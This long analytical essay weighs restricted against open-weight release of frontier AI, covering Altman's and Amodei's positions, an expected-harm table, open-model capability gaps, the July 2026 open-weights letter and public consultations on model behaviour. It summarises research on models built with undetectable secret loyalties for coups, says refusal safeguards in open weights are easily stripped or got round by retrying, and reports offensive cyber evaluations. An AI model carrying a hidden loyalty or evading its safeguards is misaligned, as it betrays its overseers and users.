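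Restricting access to a model widens the gap between insiders and everyone else, but ending the restriction doesn't change who makes decisions about the model. OpenAI can sell a closed model to a billion people and still set the terms for all of them, because it owns the model.

### Has trading liberty for safety always cost people?

Altman's belief that such power is hard to take back rests partly on a claim about history. In July, while defending open-weight models, he said, according to Politis, that every time humanity had given up freedom for security "it has suffered long-term harm". Politis may have translated his words back into English, but the claim as printed allows no exceptions, so one case in which giving up freedom for security did no long-term harm would refute it.

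Aviation safety is one example of people giving up some freedom with no obvious long-term harm to passengers. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, so people could no longer fly whatever they liked, and flying has since become one of the safest ways to travel. The worst recent failure came from too little independent oversight. The regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

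Drug approval has a more mixed record. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, an American official, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Her refusal spared the United States most of the damage, and Congress tightened the rules in 1962. But the approval process also delays drugs that work, and some patients have died waiting for them. AIDS activists protested outside the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and the agency gave patients earlier access to experimental treatments. Amodei uses drug regulation as one of his models for regulating AI, but he complains in the same essay that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the process. He wants drug approval to become faster and AI regulation to become stricter.

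The history of nuclear controls supports both sides of this argument. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the other members agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and about nine have it now. The treaty is probably part of the reason. But it also created a privileged group of countries that promised to work towards disarmament and still have their weapons more than fifty years later. This strongly supports Altman's argument, because a few countries gained power in the name of safety and never gave it up. Even so, almost nobody thinks the public should be able to buy plutonium.

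The history of emergency powers is the best evidence for his claim. In February 1933 the German government suspended basic civil liberties after the Reichstag fire, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. Egypt was under a state of emergency from 1981 to 2012. But Britain regained its freedoms after the Second World War, even though Parliament had given the government sweeping power over people and their property in 1940. Voters removed Churchill's government in 1945, and Britain abolished wartime identity cards in 1952.

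"Every time" is therefore false, but these trades do tend to go badly when the people who gain power also judge whether they still need it. British voters could dismiss their government, and American patients could put pressure on the drug regulator. Germans in 1933 soon lost any way to remove their government or put pressure on it. By this standard, a company that restricts its own model deserves suspicion, because it decides both when the danger begins and when it ends. But it is otherwise much weaker than a government, since it can't arrest anyone and usually has competitors.

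Competition also makes this power easier to take back than Altman suggests. SiliconANGLE wrote in August that Chinese open-weight models had matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if they actually trail by some months, a company can't keep a model's abilities to itself for long by withholding it.

The best reason to think AI might be different is that each generation of AI can help to build the next, as Amodei pointed out in his January essay. Whoever is ahead may be able to increase the lead until nobody can catch up. A six-month restriction would then matter far more than it does today, because the company could use the withheld model during that time to build a better one. Amodei raised this as a reason to stop authoritarian countries from gaining such a lead first, but it applies equally well to a company in San Francisco.

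### How power can build up without restrictions

Amodei shares more of Altman's worry about concentrated power than the August coverage suggested. In January he wrote that people should worry about large, established actors using AI to seize power, "likely substantially more so" than about small groups using it to kill. A government with a fully automated army would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order, and one with AI surveillance could find dissenters before they organised.

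Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most dangerous actor, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward for the head of one, but noted that they control the models and the computing power, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He wrote that they could use their products to "brainwash" those users, and he doubted that ordinary corporate governance was adequate to control the companies.

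In June Amodei compared the danger to the East India Company, which governed much of India, and wrote that AI might soon be too capable to entrust fully to companies or governments. This is close to Altman's position. Both men describe a check on companies like theirs, and Amodei is more explicit that it would apply to his own.

Amodei's proposals would, however, deliberately concentrate a good deal of power. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and to form a coalition that leads in AI, so that it can contain autocracies. He would forbid these democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he wants courts or other overseers to be able to switch off autonomous weapons. But he also says that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. His plan gives governments enormous power and relies on the institutions he is worried about to restrain them. Altman's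 historical warning is more relevant to this plan than to filters against biological weapons.

Restricted release is only part of how other researchers think a few people might use AI to take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that a coup has always needed many people's cooperation, and describe three ways advanced AI could remove that need. Political or military leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that no safety test detects and that takes effect later. Or a few insiders could have exclusive use of systems far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

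Wide release partly protects against exclusive use, and the three researchers recommend sharing advanced systems with several independent parties. But a developer still has every new model to itself before release and may keep its best ones for internal work. Wide release would not stop a president from automating the army. It could also make a secret loyalty more dangerous, since a compromised model would then be used in every ministry and newsroom. The researchers therefore also call for audits for hidden loyalties, and for governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

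People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have some influence even when they can't vote. If AI does more of this work, employers and states need people less. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies have more means to influence the state.

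This argument challenges Altman's proposal to make AI abundant and give it to everyone. Each business that replaces staff with AI may be acting sensibly, but quick adoption everywhere would bring the problem sooner. A partial answer is that people with capable AI of their own might use it to start businesses, organise politically and see through propaganda, and they would still have votes. Whether that is enough depends on how much influence those votes have once the economy no longer needs the voters' work.

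Amodei took up the same idea in January. He wrote that democracy ultimately depends on the economy being unable to run without the population. He agreed with others who had warned about the population losing this leverage, and worried that it was "already starting to happen". He compared today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, which reached about 2% of American GDP in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and he put Elon Musk's wealth at roughly $700 billion. Neither restricting a model for a few months nor releasing it would do much about these problems.

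### A worked comparison

A simple calculation makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model widely allows a catastrophe, such as an engineered plague. Let *q* be the chance that restricting it leads to lasting concentrated power. Multiply each chance by the harm it would bring, *C* for the catastrophe and *K* for the concentration of power. Wide release does less expected harm when

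*p* × *C* < *q* × *K*.

All the numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. They set the harm of a catastrophe at 100.

| *p* | *q* | *K* | Expected harm of wide release | Expected harm of restriction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 40 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Wide release |
| 5% | 10% | 40 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Restriction |
| 2% | 3% | 40 | 2.0 | 1.2 | Restriction |
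| 2% | 10% | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Restriction |
| 0.5% | 3% | 40 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Wide release |

With *q* at 10% and *K* at 40, the two choices are equally bad when *p* is 4%. Someone who thinks restrictions usually become permanent, or that a permanent loss of political freedom is nearly as bad as mass death, will accept a higher *p*. Someone who expects competitors to end any restriction within months will have a low *q* and prefer caution even when *p* is small. Altman and Amodei's disagreement could come from different estimates of any of these numbers, and it is hard to tell which because neither has published estimates of all three.

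The comparison leaves out that each policy carries some of both dangers. A restricted model may still cause a catastrophe if someone steals it or a competitor releases a similar one. Power may still concentrate after a wide release, through secret loyalties or a slow loss of economic leverage. Suppose that, in the first row, restriction leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe and wide release an 8% chance of concentrated power. The expected harm is then 2.0 + 3.2 = 5.2 for wide release and 1.0 + 4.0 = 5.0 for restriction. Restriction is now the better choice, although *p*, *q* and both harms are unchanged, because the choice depends on how much each danger grows under one policy compared with the other.

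Each danger can also make the other more likely. A terrible attack would give a government a strong excuse for emergency powers. If half of all catastrophes led to lasting concentrated power, the harm from each percentage point of *p* would rise from 1.0 to 1.2. A small group working in secret also has fewer people to notice that its systems are going wrong. If one case of concentrated power in ten ended in catastrophe, the harm from each percentage point of *q* would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Altman's argument only partly covers the first effect, since he talks about fear before a disaster and says little about fear after one. A catastrophe that followed a careless release would probably help the people who want control more than any number of warnings would.

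The biggest omission is the range of policies between the two extremes. A developer could give a model to defenders first, then release it to everyone with filters against the worst uses, while an outside body decided when the first stage should end. If that cut the chance of catastrophe to 1.2% and left the chance of concentrated power at 8.2%, the expected harm would be about 4.5, lower than at either extreme. Altman has already endorsed part of such a policy. His April principles, as The Decoder describes them, include defences that work against pathogens whatever the specific threat, and quick use of new models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Each would lower *p* without anyone having to decide who may use a model.

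The calculation also leaves out the ordinary benefits of wide access, which Altman thinks are enormous, and the many smaller harms. In an October interview with Politico, he discussed how he weighs those.

### Where Altman draws the line

When Politico's Brendan Bordelon asked how his outlook differed from Amodei's, Altman said there was "a lot of daylight" between them. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) reports that Altman contrasted OpenAI with "some of the stricter AI safety people" and said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and "people having the agency". He said lighter regulation means accepting such things while society "figures out the resilience".

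Altman would not give up those gains for a promise of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm. But he is not willing to accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI. He said he understood why some people want a single lab to hold the technology and share out the gains, but called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off", as Stanciuc reports.

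Altman therefore weighs ordinary harms against benefits, but thinks no benefit can justify catastrophe. According to Sunil, he told Fortune in a separate interview that a 10% chance of AI killing people by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had never taken such a risk and never would. He presumably meant deaths on a very large scale, since his words would otherwise cover a single death.

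A person who accepts a 5% risk and a person who insists on 0.1% could both reject 10%, but in the first rows of the table, the answer changed at a *p* of 4%. Altman also said that no lab had solved alignment, and that he got nervous when he heard of people who thought they could continue training because their model was "a nice guy". If nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe, nobody can be very sure that its risk is below whatever limit Altman has in mind. His position, also reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), is that safety should set OpenAI's pace. That is a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it leaves OpenAI to estimate the risk.

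Altman and Amodei could both oppose catastrophe and still disagree about Mythos, because they seem to differ on when a series of hacks becomes a catastrophe. Altman includes major hacks among the bad things that the world should tolerate, while Amodei restricted Mythos because he thought that hacks with its help could reach banks, power supplies and national security. They may disagree less than Altman made it sound, since he also warned Vanity Fair of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from competitors' open models and suggested that OpenAI could help its customers defend themselves.

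An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. This is a fair reply to anyone who fears that Anthropic wants to regulate every small developer, but it does less to answer Altman, because the owners of frontier models are the ones who might gain too much power.

The most damaging criticism of the interview came from people outside both companies. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent AI sceptic, accused Altman of telling the public to "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" deciding about safety for everybody else. Altman had said that "the world" should accept some harm, but people have no obvious way to refuse. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted hack is harmed by OpenAI's release policy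 whether or not it agreed to the risk. Whether a company releases a powerful model to everyone or withholds it, a few people decide how much risk everyone else will run.

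## Wide access and open-weight models as public control

Altman wants to give everybody the technology so that a few people don't decide for everybody. In remarks that Politis quoted, he said OpenAI's basic goal was to put AI in citizens' hands and let society "use it as it wishes". The public would control AI mainly by using it. People would work out for themselves what it is good for, and their combined choices would shape how it develops. How much control this gives them depends heavily on whether they rent a model or have their own copy.

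### Renting a closed model

Someone who uses ChatGPT chooses the task, can give the model standing instructions about how to answer, and can ignore the result. A business that builds on OpenAI's API has more control because it picks the model, writes instructions its customers never see, and can restrict what the model does in its product. Both can also switch to Anthropic or Google. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation ("exit") and speaking up inside it ("voice"). Users of closed models can leave fairly easily, but the developer decides how much voice they have.

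OpenAI decides nearly everything else. It trains the model, sets prices, chooses who gets the strongest version, and writes the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers as getting both models that day, but not free users.

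Software developers pay by the token, which is a word or part of one. Astra costs $8 for every million tokens it reads and $40 for every million it writes, and Sol costs a quarter as much. Reading 100,000 tokens and writing 10,000 therefore costs $1.20 with Astra and 30 cents with Sol. Few businesses would object to either price, but they have no say in what the models will cost next year.

OpenAI can also withdraw a model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though many people had grown attached to it. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT anyway in February 2026, so the protests had persuaded OpenAI to extend access by only six months.

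Switching providers helps only if another provider sells a better alternative. If the few companies with the best models all refuse the same kind of request, a customer who disagrees can only switch to a weaker model.

Even with free and unrestricted access, using AI would not be the same as controlling it. People who use a model make decisions for themselves, but many important decisions affect other people. Switching to a different chatbot won't stop a clerk's employer from automating the clerk's job. Companies also tend to listen most to the customers who spend most, so a bank with thousands of subscriptions has far more influence than a pensioner on the free plan. Altman describes a very large number of separate customers, although his word "society" suggests a single body making decisions.

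### Having a copy

Open weights let users make several decisions that OpenAI keeps for itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the benefits in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data back to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular job. It pays only for the computing. The developer can't alter or retire the model it relies on, so if GPT-4o's weights had been public, users who wanted to keep it would not have had to plead with OpenAI.

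People who have a model's weights can also change the rules it follows. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, to follow the Model Spec, but anyone with a copy can train them further to follow different rules. Unlike the customers Altman described to Senra, people who download a model can overrule the company, at least for that model.

People who run open-weight models still have to pay for the computing. The smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory and runs on a consumer laptop, while the larger one needs a single Nvidia processor, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025). The best open models are far bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier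 AI Model Works*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times as much as gpt-oss-20b.

Hardly any household owns such a machine, so most people who want Kimi K3 will rent it from a company that does. That company can set a price and turn customers away, much as OpenAI can, but many companies can host the same open model, and they have to compete with one another. Open models are also often cheap. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long cybersecurity test would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same test would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from its competitor DeepSeek.

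The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, so people who can wait that long don't need larger hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes this finding.

Having one open-weight model doesn't entitle anyone to the next. Users can retrain an old model, but very few could afford to train a new frontier model from scratch, so they depend on companies that may stop releasing weights. Meta and Alibaba both built their reputations in AI partly on open weights, but in Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, are available only through an API.

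A developer committed to open weights still controls when it releases them. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was a kind of restricted release, and as with Mythos, the developer alone made the decision.

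### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that sells a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a weak safeguard or switch the model off. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights. People copy them, share them and run them on private machines, and those copies remain even if the original download is taken down.

Open weights give people more control over AI as users but less control through law. Users like open weights partly because nobody can take them away, not even an elected government. If a parliament decided that a closed model was too dangerous, it could order the company to withdraw it immediately. It could ban the use of an open model, but it could not get rid of the copies, many of which would be abroad.

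Releasing a model's weights too early is also harder to correct than releasing them too late, because a developer can always publish later but can't recall weights that are already public. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. But waiting also has drawbacks, and a company that earns money from a closed model can always find a reason to wait longer.

Safeguards inside the model remain when its weights are released, but they are weak. Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often easily reverse this. The safeguards made little difference in AISI's tests even when the model was unmodified. V4-Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, and the testers got round this by trying again a few times.

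Other official tests had similar results. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, but may be harder to hijack than other Chinese open models.

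### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models were as good as closed ones, anyone who disliked OpenAI's terms could switch to an open model and lose nothing. The measurements support this parity only on particular tasks, although parts of the press reported in the summer of 2026 that open models had caught up. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after Kimi K3 came out, and SiliconANGLE wrote in its report on the Senra interview that Chinese companies had matched the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

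Kimi K3 came first in one prominent ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that people see. It scored 1,679 based on human judges' preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. But The Decoder contrasted this with its result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of them, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

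The British and American testers also found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would not get the same help.

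Several groups have estimated how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of these estimates.

| Source | Date | What was compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
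| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the tests do. Developers can also prepare a model for well-known public tests, so it scores better on them than on unfamiliar problems. A steady trend is hard to see. AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its estimates they were catching up. But AISI warned that this did not show whether open models could repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's October figure is also at the upper end of AISI's range.

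GLM-5.3, which came out after most of these tests, was the strongest evidence that open models had caught up with closed ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August, treated it as a match for the leading American models available to the public and asked how such a small model could perform so well. Two months later, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, scored at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. In November, closed models still took the top places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind it. Open models win on some tasks but trail by roughly three to eight months overall. The gap is longer if it includes models that developers have finished but not released.

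For most purposes, it hardly matters if an open-weight model is six months behind OpenAI's. A model that could draft a decent contract in May can still do it in November, so a customer who falls out with OpenAI can switch to an open-weight model instead of giving up AI. That limits what OpenAI can charge or demand.

A half-year delay matters much more in a contest. A hospital whose model is six months older than its attackers' is at a disadvantage, and so is a company whose model is six months older than its competitor's. AISI considers the delay useful because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models some time to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

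### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3 also started a political fight. Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models, and on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. OpenAI did not explain how that would work. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which big companies get safety rules that mainly keep out their competitors.

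On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Altman said something very similar to Senra a month later.

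The letter also discusses control, saying that customers who run open models can keep their own data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. These are real powers, but the letter is mostly about organisations and offers little to someone whose employer or government runs the model.

The signatories conceded that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also wrote that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and called for targeted laws against its unlawful uses. The signatories asked the government for restraint, more computing power for startups and researchers, and shared data and testing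 tools. The letter does not commit any signatory to publishing a model.

OpenAI's part in this confused the press. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) counted 25 signatories at the launch, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including OpenAI. Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). There were 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 by the next day, according to Microsoft.

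OpenAI had therefore gone from warning about open models to signing a letter defending them in about three days. The two positions are compatible, since the letter admits the risks, and OpenAI's spokesperson had already said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness". But signing required very little of OpenAI, because it could keep its own best models closed, as Google does. Other signatories had more obvious commercial reasons to sign, though their arguments may still be right. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and many of the startups on the list would rather not pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

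### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei gave his reasons on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

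He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where he had argued in January that defence is slower than attack.

Cybersecurity provides evidence for both sides of the debate over open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, which is faster than hospitals can change theirs.

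Epoch AI's October experiment supports the critic. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws. Here they had already found and repaired the flaws, but the attacker still had a chance because the update was slow to reach users.

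Amodei also thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main fears. An authoritarian government can use a model against its own people without releasing it, and a ban on business use is unlikely to affect terrorists. Besides the chip controls he had already called for, he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and action against industrial-scale distillation.

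Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the companies missing from the letter were "far more interesting" than those on it, The Next Web reported. Anthropic does have an interest here, since it has never released an open-weight model and its proposals on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese companies that undercut it. But a ban would have protected it more directly, and Amodei argued against one.

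His proposal for equal testing would put open models at a disadvantage. Suppose a closed model and an open one can both explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The closed model might pass because its developer filters its answers and monitors customers, while the open model might fail because anyone could remove its filter. Applying the same test to the most capable models could therefore keep open ones off the market even if no law mentions open weights. Amodei replies that testing should determine whether developers can make open models safe enough, and he pointed to early research by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio, that might help. If that research fails, a mandatory test would come close to a ban on the most capable open models.

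### What OpenAI has released

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, Altman said he was excited to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible", as Fortune (2025) reported. A few weeks earlier, he had postponed the release for more safety tests because OpenAI could not take the weights back afterwards. Before publishing them, the company also imitated a malicious user by training the larger model further on biology and cybersecurity data. It concluded that even this version fell short of "High" capability on its own risk scale. Testing what other people could turn the model into is a sensible way to prepare for an irreversible release.

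OpenAI kept its best model, GPT-5, closed and launched it two days after gpt-oss. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5 scores 150 and gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, scores about 141. That model was probably not the strongest open one at the time, since a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released eleven days earlier scores about 146, although the margins of error overlap. By April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had reached 152. Anyone who wants a strong open model they can control will probably get it from a Chinese company.

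OpenAI has released few open-weight models since. In October 2025 it added gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that sort content according to a policy the user writes. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE still named only the original two when it described OpenAI's open models. The entries from late September to early November in *Release*, a list on OpenAI's website, are all closed products, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator.

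The capabilities of OpenAI's strongest models show why it might be reluctant to release their weights. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said such a model needed stronger safeguards. By the end of that month Astra had a standard API price, and in November OpenAI released Astra's successor to ordinary subscribers.

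This policy is more open than Anthropic's original one for Mythos, and it fits what Altman says about access. But OpenAI also favours some users over others. Its spokesperson said in July that the country should get "the most powerful AI tools into the hands of cyber defenders", and OpenAI announced in August that it was expanding Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme. Anthropic's Project Glasswing likewise gives vetted organisations early use of its cybersecurity models, and in both programmes the company decides who counts as a defender.

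OpenAI can sell Astra to the public because it can monitor its use and cut off people who misuse it. It would lose both powers if it published the weights. If Astra is safe to sell only with these controls, OpenAI has the same reason as Amodei to keep it closed, despite the letter it signed. The public can then rent OpenAI's best models, but people who want a model that no company can take away must wait several months for another developer to publish a similar one.

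## Public input into how models behave and who shares the gains

People who rent a closed model can't change the rules its developer trained into it, but the developer can ask them what those rules should be, as OpenAI has done several times. At a company event in April 2026, Altman said that people mean two things by democratising AI: shared access and a "voice in where it's all going to go". He said the second requires a way for people's input to be "captured back into the system". The transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) mixes up the speakers, but these words are almost certainly his.

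A company that consults people can ignore what they say, but if people have control, the company has to do what they decide. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, made a similar distinction in her 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". She put consultation on the fourth of eight rungs and called it tokenism when residents had no assurance that officials would act on what they heard.

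### The first experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning team held online discussions with Americans about how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars, and produced guidelines that at least 70% of people supported in every demographic group it checked. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions for now. It later set up a Collective Alignment team, which OODA Loop describes as an outgrowth of the grants, to build public input into its products.

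Anthropic went further that year and trained a model on principles chosen by the public. It trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own responses. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more than Anthropic's did.

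A small model trained on the public constitution was less biased across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. Anthropic never sold that research model, but it chose one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to add to the constitution of Claude 3, a commercial model released in 2024.

### The Model Spec survey

OpenAI accepts in principle that the public should have a say. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that "broad bounds set by society" should determine how AI behaves. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that by February 2025 the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, it published the results of a full survey in *Collective alignment* (2025).

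OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Roughly a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each saw between five and twenty requests to a chatbot, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best response. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had generated three answers to represent different opinions and the fourth with GPT-4o.

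The company then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, to compare the document with the public's preferences. People agreed with this automated judge about 80% of the time. Agreement with it was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, as it did in later work, a random ranking would agree about half the time. The company also chose the requests, generated the answers and built the judge. It acknowledged that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the judge interpreted the Spec, which would make the document seem closer to public opinion than its wording is.

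OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they made the judge agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But no researcher can read the answers of millions of people, so a much larger consultation would depend more on AI to interpret them.

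### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording of one change OpenAI adopted, which concerned political persuasion. The earlier text allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new text allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns, so ChatGPT could write a leaflet attacking a named senator for all the voters in a state. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The change clarified the rule, and OpenAI gave up little by making it.

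OpenAI was less willing to follow public preferences it considered risky. Many participants favoured political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a huge scale. A large share also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed more research and better safeguards first. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would get erotica that December, adding that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", but the company then postponed it. OpenAI was not bound by the survey to make the change or to meet a deadline, so it could decide the timing itself.

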